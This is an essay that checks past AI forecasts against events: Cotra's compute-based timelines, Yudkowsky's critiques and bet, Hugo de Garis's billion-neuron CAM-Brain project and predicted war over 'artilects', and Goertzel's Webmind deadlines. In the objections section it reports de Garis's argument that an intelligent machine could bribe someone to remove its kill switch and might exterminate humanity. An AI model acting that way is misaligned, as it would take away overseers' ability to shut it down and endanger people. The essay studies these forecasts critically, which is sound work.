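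The last conversation is about a 2020 report that Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a neural network about as capable as the brain, and projected when someone could afford it. According to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she put the chance of world-transforming AI arriving at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

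The report allowed for better methods by assuming that the computing power needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the period from 2006 to 2021, when it implies that methods became roughly fifty times more efficient. If so, the methods of 2006, from before deep learning took over the field, should have been able to match the AI of 2021 when given fifty times the computing power. He found this absurd because he thought new methods open up abilities that the old ones could not reach with any realistic amount of computing power.

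Yudkowsky also noticed that the report's median was thirty years away, and he cited Charles Platt's rule that people always forecast AI thirty years ahead. Platt's complaint about AI enthusiasts had led Vinge to name specific years. Yudkowsky suspected that the thirty years in Vinge's abstract were a deliberate joke about Platt's rule, and thought that the range of 2005 to 2030 should count as Vinge's real forecast.

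Near the end, the imagined funder asks how its estimate can be both meaningless and too late. Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice" to this. He replies that the method gives very little information about when AGI will arrive, and that he separately expects it sooner than the report suggests because future AI methods should need less computing power than present ones. He doesn't put a number on this.

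Events since then have supported the second claim more than the first. By late 2026 a median around 2050 looks too late, but developers got this far while staying within deep learning and using enormous amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky had suspected that the exact GPT design, trained with the methods of the time, would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. This is hard to judge because developers went well past GPT-4 by adding reinforcement learning as well as computing power. Still, hardware was a better guide than the comparison with 20 watts suggests.

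The essay may also be unfair to Moravec. Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to have it by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast that AI would transform the world somewhere between those dates, with wide error bars. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found that Moravec had predicted in *Mind Children* that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. Earlier in the discussion, Yudkowsky had suggested that Moravec might have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998, as his first prediction began to look less likely. The writer Gwern later called the prediction for $1,000 computers "remarkably accurate" and wrote of Moravec's "vindication".

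Christiano reads 2010 as only the earliest plausible date, which would mean Yudkowsky was arguing against a much bolder forecast than the one actually made. The point about the missing graph also applies to the later dates, though a wide range allows more for ignorance about software.

### What Yudkowsky now says about timing

In the same essay, Yudkowsky calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He says he has not tried to estimate a median date for AGI, because he fears his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He also worries about the effect of such dates on people's mental health. But he admits he behaves like someone whose median is "well before 2050".

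Yudkowsky moves his expectations somewhat later because events have tended to come more slowly than he guessed. This is a sensible correction for someone who once expected the singularity in 2008, but nobody can check how large it is unless he gives a number.

He advises planning for two years' warning at most. People foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Two years beforehand, some were still saying that each was fifty years away. He took a similar view in an earlier interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Asked about an ideal world, he imagined well-paid researchers working on AGI in secret on an island, still "to an unknown deadline".

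Yudkowsky has bet money on only one recent date, 2030, in a wager with the economist Bryan Caplan. Under the terms Caplan published in January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

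*Biological Anchors* describes this as 50–50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". The odds are less dramatic if we allow for interest. At 2 percent a year above inflation, $200 after thirteen years is worth about $155 at the start, so Yudkowsky breaks even when:

100 = 155 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 35%

Here *p* is the chance that AI ends the world before the bet's deadline. He could therefore have taken the bet while thinking he would probably lose it. The bet is also about extinction, so he could lose it even if superhuman AI arrives before 2030. As of December 2026, the bet has about three years to run.

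His recent warnings don't depend on a year. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional forecast with no date, and they argue that it is easier to predict what superintelligence would do than when it will arrive.

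## De Garis's plan for a billion-neuron artificial brain by 2001

From 1993 de Garis led the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a telecommunications research institute in Kyoto. Its eight-year "CAM-Brain" project aimed to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Unlike Yudkowsky, who never had the means to build the machine his dates depended on, de Garis had a laboratory, a team and, eventually, a computer made for the job.

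De Garis meant his billion-neuron brain to control a robot kitten, and a human brain has roughly a hundred times as many neurons. His forecast was therefore about engineering, not AGI or the singularity, though he saw the project as an early step towards artilects. It is still a good test of his judgement, because he was predicting the progress of his own project.

### Neural circuits that grow and evolve

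A neural network is made of simple units called neurons. Each one adds up the signals it receives from others and sends out a signal if the total is high enough. What the network does depends on how the neurons are connected. De Garis didn't want to choose the connections by hand, so he used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The program starts with random strings of bits, called chromosomes, builds a network from each one and scores how well each network performs a task. It discards the worst chromosomes, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for hundreds of generations.

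De Garis first used the method to make a pair of simulated stick legs walk. He then evolved a separate network for each behaviour of "Lizzy", a simulated four-legged creature that could walk, turn, peck at food and mate. Other networks detected prey and predators and switched Lizzy from one behaviour to another. De Garis (1996) recalled in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* that virtually every network he tried to evolve worked. A brain would need thousands of networks. But each new one slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, and *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) put the practical limit at about a dozen.

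His solution was to grow the networks inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at each tick of a clock. Each cell's new state follows fixed rules that depend only on its own state and its neighbours' states. With suitable rules, lines of cells behave like nerve fibres that lengthen, branch and carry signals. Ordinary memory chips could store billions of cells cheaply, and special computers called cellular automata machines, or CAMs, could update them very fast.

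In the first version, growth instructions travelled along a trail of cells and made it extend, turn or split when they reached the end. When an outgoing fibre (axon) ran into an incoming one (dendrite), they formed a connection (synapse). After growth finished, the same trails carried neural signals and the program scored the circuit. The genetic algorithm changed only the sequence of growth instructions. De Garis wrote the grid's rules by hand, which took him years. A flat grid needed more than 11,000 rules, and its fibres kept colliding because they couldn't pass over each other. He expected the three-dimensional version to need about 150,000 rules.

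### The arithmetic behind the deadline

De Garis put his promise of a "Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001" in the title of one 1996 paper and gave the calculation behind it in another. His workstation took 6.6 minutes to grow and test one circuit of four neurons, so a run of 100 generations with ten circuits in each took 4.6 days. The CAM-8, a machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), could do the same run in under a minute. Scaling the time in proportion to the number of neurons, he calculated that ten CAM-8s would need about three and a half hours for a thousand neurons and 3,500 hours, or nearly five months, for a million.

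He also assumed that the speed and the density of electronics would each double every two years. Over eight years each would improve 16-fold, so:

3,500 hours ÷ (16 × 16) ≈ 14 hours for a million neurons

14 hours × 1,000 ≈ 19 months for a billion neurons

With a hundred machines instead of ten, the time would fall to about two months.

De Garis was writing in December 1995, so at most six years were left, not eight. Six years of doubling gives a factor of 8 × 8 = 64, which makes every time estimate four times as long. The plan could have survived that error alone, since a hundred machines could still have finished in eight months. More seriously, he allowed a billion neurons no more generations of evolution than he allowed four. He had calculated the time needed to test large circuits, but not the time needed to find good ones. He did warn that his estimates left out "human thinking time",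 which became the main obstacle.

In 1997 de Garis gave a seminar at the Krasnow Institute in Virginia. In the abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he reported that his group had already created circuits with 10 million neurons and expected to reach a billion on time, so 2001 was a prediction as well as a target date (de Garis, 1997).

The figure of 10 million had been on de Garis's web page since at least November 1996, when the Australian writer Damien Broderick copied it into a mailing-list post called *de Garis brain project*. Broderick (1997), in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, found it still there thirteen months later. De Garis didn't explain what these neurons did. In 1995 he had filled the memory of his CAM-8 with 25,000 neurons and hung a poster of them on his wall to show visitors what was coming, but those neurons had no connections yet.

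He also expected to finish a faster machine, the robot kitten, and the design of a brain with 10,000 separate circuits to control the kitten, all by the end of 1997. He finished none of them on time.

### The CAM-Brain Machine

The engineer Michael Korkin built the faster machine at his company Genobyte in Colorado. He delivered it to ATR in 1999, and research on it began that December.

The thousands of hand-written rules would not fit on Korkin's chips, so de Garis's group had switched to a simpler model. Each fibre was now one cell wide, and each signal was a single bit. Every cell held six bits of the chromosome, one for each of its faces, and these bits guided how fibres grew through it. A neuron was a small counter that went up or down by one with each incoming signal and fired when it passed a threshold, usually two.

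De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, describe the hardware. It had 72 programmable chips, whose circuits software can rewire. Together they held one cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or 13,824, with room for up to 1,152 neurons. The group called the circuit in such a cube a module. To evolve one, the machine might have to grow and test 60,000 circuits and run each for 1,000 ticks:

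60,000 × 13,824 × 1,000 ≈ 829 billion cell updates

The CAM-8 needed up to 69 minutes to evolve a module, so 10,000 modules would have taken it about 500 days. The new machine performed up to 150 billion updates a second and could evolve even a demanding module in about six seconds.

The machine was also meant to run the finished brain. It would load each module into the cube in turn, run it for 96 ticks and save its output for other modules to use. With 32,768 modules, it could run each one for 288 ticks per second, which the designers thought was fast enough to control a robot.

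That many modules hold at most 37.7 million neurons. By December 1998, when they wrote this description, de Garis and colleagues had therefore cut their target from a billion neurons to 40 million, though they insisted that a billion was "still reachable if we really want". Korkin later doubled the number of modules to about 64,000. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself* reports that the resulting machine, with 74.5 million neurons, entered the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records* as the most complex artificial brain. The record was really for capacity, because nobody had yet designed a brain to put in the machine.

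### What the modules could do

Before the machine arrived, the group evolved sample modules in software. One computed "exclusive or", whose output should be on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. After about 20 generations, the best circuit gave the right output on 240 of 256 ticks and erred only while the signals were still crossing the module. Another module was a timer that stayed off for 30 ticks, on for 20 and off for another 20. Evolution found a perfect version in about 150 generations.

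The group was proudest of a motion detector. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had won a Nobel Prize partly for discovering cells in a cat's brain that respond to lines at a particular angle. De Garis's module fired much more often when a horizontal line moved down its 12-by-12 grid of inputs than when random points lit up. But he tested it only against random points, so the test didn't show whether it would ignore lines at other angles, as Hubel and Wiesel's cells do.

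These modules showed that evolution could produce useful circuits even from very crude neurons, but the problems they solved were small and had known answers. When the group asked for a module that could reproduce a varying curve, like the signal that moves a leg, the module could follow the curve only for a short time. A longer movement would have needed several modules running in turn.

### The robot kitten

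De Garis called the kitten "Robokoneko", from the Japanese for "robot child cat". The design was about 25 centimetres long and had 23 motors, a camera, microphones and touch sensors. The brain was far too big to fit inside the kitten, so it would control the kitten by radio.

De Garis and colleagues chose a robot kitten partly for publicity. They wanted a demonstration that people could understand without a PhD, and hoped that media attention would bring funding after 2001. They aimed to make a casual observer feel that the robot "has a brain behind it", a loose standard that a cleverly programmed toy might meet.

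The kitten's movements also couldn't be evolved quickly on the robot itself, because a genetic algorithm has to test thousands of candidates and a real robot can't try thousands of ways of walking in a few seconds. The group therefore planned to evolve the movements in commercial simulation software, at software speed, and then train modules to reproduce the results. De Garis and Korkin admitted that this went against the idea of evolving in hardware, but they expected most modules to deal with perception and decisions rather than movement.

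In December 1998 the group expected to build the kitten's brain in 1999. In early 2001 de Garis and Korkin still expected the kitten to be running around the laboratory "in about 2 years".

By then de Garis had moved to Starlab, a private research company in Brussels. In February 2001, he wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) that his team was starting to design and build a brain of nearly 100 million neurons, and that the next one, "in about 4 years", should have a billion. This moved the deadline from 2001 to about 2005, which he also missed.

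### Why the number of neurons was a poor guide

De Garis conceded in the same essay that size and speed don't automatically produce intelligence, though he thought intelligence required them, but he still measured his progress by the number of neurons.

The billion-neuron figure doesn't measure what each neuron could do. De Garis's neurons were counters with one-bit signals, and for years his group assumed that a finished module would never learn. They did not begin to think that signals circulating inside a module might serve as a memory until late 1998.

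It also leaves out how the neurons are arranged. *The brain of new machine* attributes the superiority of a rat's brain to its architecture and puts its neuron count at 21 million, which is closer to estimates for the cortex alone. De Garis's machine had room for more than three times as many. In January 2000 Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, and that it takes in further detail from the world as it grows. He wrote that de Garis would "just wind up with a big honkin' earthworm" unless he had a plan for getting equal richness into his network.

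Later work supports this criticism. In 2009, an IBM team under Dharmendra Modha simulated about a billion neurons, roughly as many as in a cat's brain and in a similar arrangement. The simulation matched de Garis's number but didn't behave like a cat, and Scientific American's *artificial brains are imminent not* rejects the idea that such projects put artificial brains within reach. By contrast, AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won much of the field over to deep learning in 2012, had only about 650,000 neurons, less than a hundredth of what de Garis's machine could hold.

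### Why joining the modules was the hard part

A genetic algorithm has to score each candidate module, so someone must decide in advance what the module should do. That is easy for a detector of moving lines but much harder for a module deep inside the brain, which takes its inputs from other modules and sends its output to still others. To write 64,000 such specifications, de Garis's "brain architects" would have had to know how a kitten's mind divides into 64,000 parts. Nobody knew that, and the genetic algorithm couldn't discover it, because it could only evolve modules whose functions had already been specified.

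Goertzel saw this limitation at the time. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, from about 2001, he praises the machine but calls it artificial to have to specify exactly which outputs a network should give for which inputs. Learning to deal with other minds, for example, doesn't involve one right output for each input.

De Garis and Korkin estimated that an engineer would need 30 minutes on average to think up a module's function and its score. At that rate, 64,000 modules would take 32,000 hours of work, which they expected a team of 16 to complete in two years. The estimate does not include time for debugging the assembled brain.

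The brain probably wouldn't have worked at first, because errors build up. De Garis expected signals to pass through 20 or more modules in a row. If each module gave the right output 95 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, the chance of a signal getting through 20 of them correctly would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Good architects can add modules that check or outvote others, but they need to know where the mistakes come from. In an email of February 2000, de Garis wrote, "I have no idea how my evolved circuits do their thing." He thought this hardly mattered, because there would be too many circuits for anyone to study.

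In the same email, written less than two years before the deadline, he called joining the modules "my biggest challenge" and admitted that he had no experience of it yet.

Later large networks mostly avoid the problem because their developers specify only what the whole network should produce. A method called backpropagation then calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts all the connections together, so the inner parts come to fit one another without anyone deciding what each should do. By 2020 OpenAI had used this method to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable values. De Garis deserves credit for betting on very large networks in the early 1990s, when most had tens or hundreds of neurons, but he was wrong about how people would get them to work.

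In Goertzel's profile, de Garis says that real AI "is still many decades away" and that "we still haven't a clue how the brain works", or even what an idea is or how the brain stores a memory. He thought people would first have to scan the brain in detail, which he put a decade or two away. He could still expect a billion-neuron "brain" within a few years because by "artificial brain" he meant any assembly of tens of thousands of evolved modules.

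### Starlab, Utah and Xiamen

De Garis left ATR in February 2000, frustrated with life in Japan. Starlab bought its own CAM-Brain Machine for about half a million dollars, and the machine arrived that summer. De Garis's account of what followed appears in a mailing-list post by Broderick (2002), *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*.

The first building had poor air conditioning, and switching on the machine often cut the power. The machine worked well after Starlab moved to a better building, but de Garis suspected that by then the company's head thought it was a dud. Starlab didn't pay the full price, and de Garis's hardware partner switched the machine off over the internet. In June 2001 Starlab went bankrupt. De Garis had invested $100,000 of his own money in the company and had seen the machine run for only about a month. He found watching it evolve circuits in a few seconds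 "breath taking".

He blamed the bankruptcy for the end of the project and wrote that an artificial brain "could have happened in 2001/2002". The bankruptcy explains why the work stopped, but not why he missed the deadline, because he had given up on a billion neurons for 2001 by the end of 1998 and estimated that even the smaller brain would take 16 people two years. The last CAM-Brain paper, De Garis and Korkin (2002), *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, came out in January 2002 and still described the kitten's brain as something Starlab would build, "starting in 2001".

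De Garis moved to Utah State University and turned to quantum computing. He hoped, too optimistically, that a quantum computer could score every possible chromosome at once and make evolution unnecessary. A quantum computer can process many candidates together, but a measurement returns only one, and the best quantum method for a general search still needs about the square root of the original number of steps. For the CAM-Brain Machine's 91,008-bit chromosomes, that would be around 2^45,504 steps.

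De Garis returned to evolved modules in China. In 2008 he started a four-year project at Xiamen University with about 20 people, including Goertzel, and a budget of 10.5 million yuan, then about $1.5 million. In *The China-Brain Project* (2009), de Garis, Zhou and colleagues planned a brain of 10,000 to 50,000 modules for a two-legged robot. De Garis no longer gave a neuron target, but he still wanted casual observers to feel that the robot "has a brain behind it".

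After six months the team had evolved detectors for faces, shoes and mobile phones. The shoe detector rejected faces about 95 percent of the time. The team used the manufacturer's software for the robot's movements instead of evolving them. It planned to design a first "micro-brain" of about a dozen modules in November 2008. Lizzy had also used about a dozen modules in the early 1990s, though with much simpler inputs.

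De Garis retired in 2010, before the project was due to end. The chapter *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) still presented the brain as something to be built.

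## De Garis's timeline for artilects and a war over them

De Garis planned to build his artificial brain in eight years but expected artilects to take most of a century. He thought people would split over whether to build such machines and, late in the twenty-first century, fight a war over it that would kill billions. Most of this forecast isn't due yet, but many of the earlier dates he gave for the technologies he thought artilects would need have passed.

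### From two generations to the end of the century

De Garis wrote the first version of *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) in May 1989, when he was starting out in AI research in Brussels. He expected "brain-like" computers with millions or even billions of artificial neurons within one to two human generations, and later in the paper he put the time frame at 20 to 50 years, which means 2009 to 2039. Neuroscientists would experiment on these computers, learn how the brain works and help engineers build artilects. The main question in world politics would then be whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species.

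The claim about neurons came true early in that window, when IBM simulated about a billion of them in 2009. But de Garis used the word "artilect" only for a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, beyond human control. Nobody has built one yet, and his window for it ends in 2039.

By 1996 he expected people to face artilects only "late into the 21st century", in a passage that the encyclopedia article *Hugo de Garis* quotes. His forecast had moved several decades later in seven years, while Yudkowsky's dates were mostly getting earlier. De Garis didn't explain the change. Part of the reason may be that his 1989 forecast was about what would be technically possible, while his 1996 forecast was about when people would have to face artilects.

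After that, his timeline hardly moved. In *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book he published in 2005, de Garis (2001) doubted that machines would reach human intelligence within 50 years. He expected to die in the 2030s without seeing a true artilect. His 2008 conference paper of the same title still put the war late in the century.

### How the war was supposed to start

De Garis's sequence begins with household robots. People buy machines that clean, teach and keep them company, then replace them every few years with more intelligent ones. Eventually the owners notice that the robots are approaching their own intelligence and ask how far this will go. By then researchers and journalists have been arguing about the question for years, and priests and politicians join in.

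De Garis predicted that two camps would form. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, which they see as the next step in evolution and almost as gods. They accept the risk that artilects might exterminate humanity. "Terrans", whom de Garis called "Terras" in 1989, think no such risk is acceptable, so nobody must ever build an artilect. "Cyborgs" would rather become artilects by adding components to their brains. De Garis usually grouped them with the Cosmists, because he thought Terrans would see an advanced Cyborg as an "artilect in human disguise".

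In the 2001 draft, some disaster then turns the public against the machines. A household robot might poison its owners, or soldier robots might get out of control. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry, perhaps including Japan, resist at first because they fear losing sales to rivals that ignore the ban. In the end nearly every government adopts the Terran position, and the remaining Cosmists go underground.

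De Garis called the rest speculation. A few hundred Cosmists set up a secret colony in the asteroid belt, disguised as a mining company, where they build artilects and weapons. The Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other, and war breaks out. In the 2008 version, the Terrans strike first, before the artilects become too powerful to stop. They seize control of a world government, which he thought likely to exist by mid-century, and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists expected the attack and fight back.

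He got the death toll from a graph of major wars, with 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If we take 75 million for the last of these, the toll rose 75-fold in 130 years, or tenfold about every 70 years. Extending the line from 1945 to 2090 gives:

75 million × 10^(145/70) ≈ 9 billion

That is more than the number of people alive today. The line runs through three exceptionally large wars, and no war since 1945 has come close to it. It might still be a fair guess at how many people a world war fought with the weapons of 2090 could kill, but it gives no reason to expect such a war.

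### The brain, the hand-held computer and the asteroid

De Garis thought artilects could be "trillions of trillions" of times more capable than people. In 2008 he supported this with an estimate of how many bits the brain processes each second:

10^11 neurons × 10^4 connections each × 10 signals per second = 10^16

He compared this with an "Avogadro machine", a hand-held computer that stores one bit on each of its trillion trillion atoms and can switch each atom in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second:

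10^24 atoms × 10^15 switches per second = 10^39

De Garis gave the result as roughly 10^40, which is 10^24 times the brain's rate. For an asteroid-sized computer, he gave 10^52, or 10^36 times the brain's rate.

In 1989 de Garis put the number of neurons in the brain at a trillion, and in 2001 at tens of billions. Such errors hardly affect his comparison, because the hand-held machine would be far ahead of the brain by either figure.

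The calculation suggests that the brain is far below the physical limit of computing, provided engineers can deal with the heat. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit always releases heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a machine that erased 10^40 bits per second would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that an ordinary computer this dense would explode. He relied instead on "reversible" computing, in which the machine copies its answer and then runs the calculation backwards, so it never has to erase the intermediate steps. But reversible circuits tend to give off more heat the faster they run, so he couldn't assume that femtosecond switching would release none.

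None of this gives a date, because a physical limit doesn't determine how quickly people will approach it, and an artilect wouldn't have to come anywhere near it. De Garis noted in 2008 that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10^16 but "far from being intelligent by human standards". By 2018 Summit was ten times faster than the brain figure. He thought building an artilect also required knowing how the brain produces intelligence, which neuroscientists would have to work out piece by piece over many decades. His date for artilects therefore depends on a guess about neuroscience. This was more careful than assuming that thinking machines would arrive as soon as the hardware was fast enough, but he had no trend to base the guess on.

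### The dates that have come due

Most of the intermediate dates come from the 2001 draft.

| What de Garis expected | When | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectuals debate the rise of artilects vigorously | 2000–2010 | Right for a small circle |
| An artificial-brain industry is on its feet | 2010 | Wrong |
| That industry is worth over $1 trillion | 2020 | Wrong |
| Memory chips can store one bit per atom | About 2020 | Wrong |
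| Scientists can scan a human brain and copy it into a computer | About 2021 | Wrong |
| Tiny robots build things atom by atom | 2020–2030 | Open, but very unlikely |
| The first "interestingly" intelligent artilects appear | Not before 2030 | Probably too late |
| Machines reach human intelligence | Probably not before 2051 | Open, but looks too late |

The prediction of one bit per atom matters most, because the Avogadro machine depends on it. In the draft, de Garis made it conditional on Moore's law continuing until 2020. In his essay of the same year, he called it likely that Moore's law would continue that long and thought one bit per atom "very probably" possible within a generation. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but they needed a laboratory microscope and temperatures near absolute zero. A hand-held drive today stores roughly 10^13 bits, a hundred billion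 times fewer than an Avogadro machine would.

His date was too early even if Moore's law had continued perfectly. In the essay he wrote that components halve in size roughly every year. But if the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, their width halves only every four. The most advanced chips of 2001 had features about 130 nanometres wide, and de Garis put the width of an atom at a tenth of a nanometre:

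4 years × log₂(130 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 41 years

So chips would have reached the scale of atoms in the early 2040s.

De Garis was too optimistic about the supporting technologies and, it seems, too pessimistic about AI. He thought engineers would need nanotechnology to study the brain, and an understanding of the brain to build intelligent machines. Developers instead built machines that converse fluently by training large neural networks on data, without nanotechnology or a theory of how the brain works.

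### If AI develops too fast for a war

A reader of his early essays pointed out that the forecast depends on AI developing slowly. If machines went from promising to superhuman very quickly, everyone would learn whether they were hostile before Cosmists and Terrans had finished arguing or gone to war. De Garis said this criticism made him think more than any other.

He replied by defining the "climbing time", the number of years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of explosive growth. He accepted that if it was less than about five years, there would be no war between Cosmists and Terrans, although humans might still have to fight the artilects. He expected the climbing time to last at least ten years and probably much longer, starting no earlier than 2030. By then, he thought, space travel should be cheap enough for many Cosmists to leave the Earth.

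The war is therefore a conditional forecast, and the condition now looks doubtful. If Vinge is right that explosive growth will begin by the end of 2030, de Garis is probably wrong about the war. If we take GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first sign of real intelligence, the climbing time would be less than eight years, which is long enough for a bitter public dispute but hardly long enough to set up a rebel colony in the asteroid belt.

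### What he has said since

De Garis kept to his slower timeline in later interviews. Bayley interviewed him for *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis* during his years at Xiamen University. De Garis rejected the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines because he thought people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. In the introduction, Bayley puts the world war within 30 years, but de Garis said it would come in the late twenty-first century.

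Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, likewise reports that de Garis expected the war in the second half of the century. The only new date was for the public debate. De Garis expected "species dominance" to be a mainstream issue by 2014, helped by a Hollywood film due in 2013 that he was advising on. This was somewhat too early. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* found a wide audience in 2014, but the subject reached most people only after chatbots became popular in late 2022.

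Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarises a more recent interview with de Garis, who is now so impressed by AI systems that he treats them almost as intellectual companions. He remains torn between the two camps and doubts that people can guarantee lasting control over self-improving machines. The summary lists AI timelines among the topics but gives no dates, so it's unclear whether recent progress has changed his timeline.

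### Objections and replies

In one chapter of the 2001 draft, de Garis answered readers' objections, many of which were about whether artilects would be dangerous at all. One reader observed that humans evolved past the apes without exterminating them. De Garis answered that we kill cows for meat and kill mosquitoes without a thought, and that nobody could be sure which of these attitudes an artilect would take towards us. When others suggested a kill switch, he replied that an intelligent machine would know about it and might offer someone a bribe, perhaps a cure for cancer, to remove it. If the artilect was spread across a network like the internet, switching it off could also put millions of people out of work.

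Another suggestion was to build respect for humans into artilects, as Isaac Asimov's laws did for his fictional robots. De Garis thought this impossible because engineers would have to evolve artilects, as he evolved his modules, and wouldn't understand the result. His method didn't catch on, but his objection is still relevant because developers don't fully understand the networks they train either.

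These are good reasons to worry about artilects, but they don't show that people would go to war over them. A more direct objection was that humans and machines might merge, leaving nobody to fight. De Garis replied that this would prevent a war only if everyone changed at the same rate. He thought many people would refuse, and imagined mothers horrified at the idea of turning their babies into something alien. This is plausible, but people who refuse an implant for their own child don't necessarily want to kill those who accept one.

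When friends asked whether a catastrophe could be avoided, de Garis listed eight alternatives and judged each improbable. But if eight mutually exclusive outcomes each have a 5 percent chance, there is a 40 percent chance that one of them will happen. He also called one alternative, in which the artilects develop gradually, ignore humans and leave the planet, "definitely a plausible scenario". He dismissed it because he thought Terran leaders would never take the risk. His list is hard to reconcile with his introduction, where he calls a major war "almost certain".

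Some critics doubted de Garis himself. One newsletter mocked him for warning about robots while helping to invent them and looking for a Hollywood agent. He answered that he was a Cosmist at heart but thought the public should have the chance to stop people like him. De Garis had urged the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects. Singer told him he couldn't decide between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

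### The politics of 2025 and 2026

People now campaign openly on both sides. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. On the other side, Goertzel, who worked with de Garis at Xiamen, argued for decentralised acceleration in a debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

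De Garis deserves partial credit for this part of his forecast. He predicted the dispute in 1989, when few people took the subject seriously. He also expected calls for a ban and thought military rivalry would make one hard to agree on. By 2001 he had identified the United States and China as the main rivals.

De Garis's two camps only loosely match the sides in today's dispute. His Cosmists and Terrans agree that artilects might wipe out humanity, but disagree about whether creating godlike beings is worth that risk. Today's dispute is largely about how big the risk is. Goertzel is optimistic that superintelligence will be good for people, so he isn't asking anyone to sacrifice humanity for it. The 2025 statement would allow superintelligence once it is safe, whereas a Terran would never allow it. Better evidence about the risk could narrow today's disagreement, but it wouldn't settle a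 conflict over whether humanity should give way to something greater.

As evidence of how bitter the conflict would become, de Garis cited a vote he held after his talks. He expected about 10 percent of the audience to favour building artilects, but the split was usually close to even. People who attend a talk about artilects may not be typical, though. He also noticed that most of his listeners were torn, as he was, and people who see both sides seem unlikely to start a war.

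A ban might also be easier to enforce than he feared. He worried that people could build artilects in their basements with nanotechnology, so that even democracies would have to spy on their citizens. Today's most capable models need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and governments could close these centres without having to track down individual builders.

De Garis never expected a war this early, so the absence of one doesn't count against him yet. But the dispute is only weak evidence that he is right about the war, since people have argued bitterly over nuclear power and genetically modified crops for decades without fighting wars over them.

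## Goertzel's repeated forecasts of AGI within about ten years

Goertzel worked with de Garis in Xiamen but expected thinking machines much sooner than de Garis did. For most of his career he has said that AGI could arrive in about ten years or less, usually provided that people put enough money and effort into building it. His forecasts are easy to convert into calendar years, but it is harder to decide what counts as a miss when the money he asked for didn't come.

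### Webmind's deadline of 2002

Goertzel's first attempt was Webmind Inc., a company he dates on his CV from 1997 to March 2001. It had offices in New York and Brazil and, at one point, about 130 employees. He wanted to write a program that could read the internet, understand much of it and add new information of its own. He thought this could turn the whole network into a "global brain".

Goertzel's first deadline was for a demonstration. The sceptical blog post *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008) quotes an early promise that the public could see a prototype on his website in mid-1997. He had only started programming the system in April of that year.

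Goertzel based Webmind's design on his theory that a mind is a population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another, create new agents and together form larger patterns. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalls that the theory ruled out ways of building a thinking machine but didn't specify exactly how to build one. His 1994 prototype did little except use up the computer's memory.

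By 1999 the team was sorting the agents into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. Some agents worked like a neural network and found loose associations between ideas, which guided the reasoning agents. A process that imitated evolution produced new concepts, which the reasoning agents then evaluated.

When these parts began to work together, Goertzel thought real intelligence was "just around the corner". Then the growing complexity strained the code so badly that the team rewrote the core. At the end of 2000 he again thought they were close, because they had written nearly all the code and were ready to start teaching the program. But the version they completed in early 2001 was hundreds of times too slow to teach. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and it ran too slowly for anyone to do enough experiments to find the right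 values. In April 2001, with the company going bankrupt, he still called the machine three-quarters finished and compared it to a rocket that needed only its nosecone.

If three quarters of the machine took four years, the last quarter should take another sixteen months, until August 2002. The managers of Webmind Inc. gave a similar date in their statement on the coming bankruptcy, writing that they had planned to complete the program in mid-2002 and that it would then display "true human-level intelligence".

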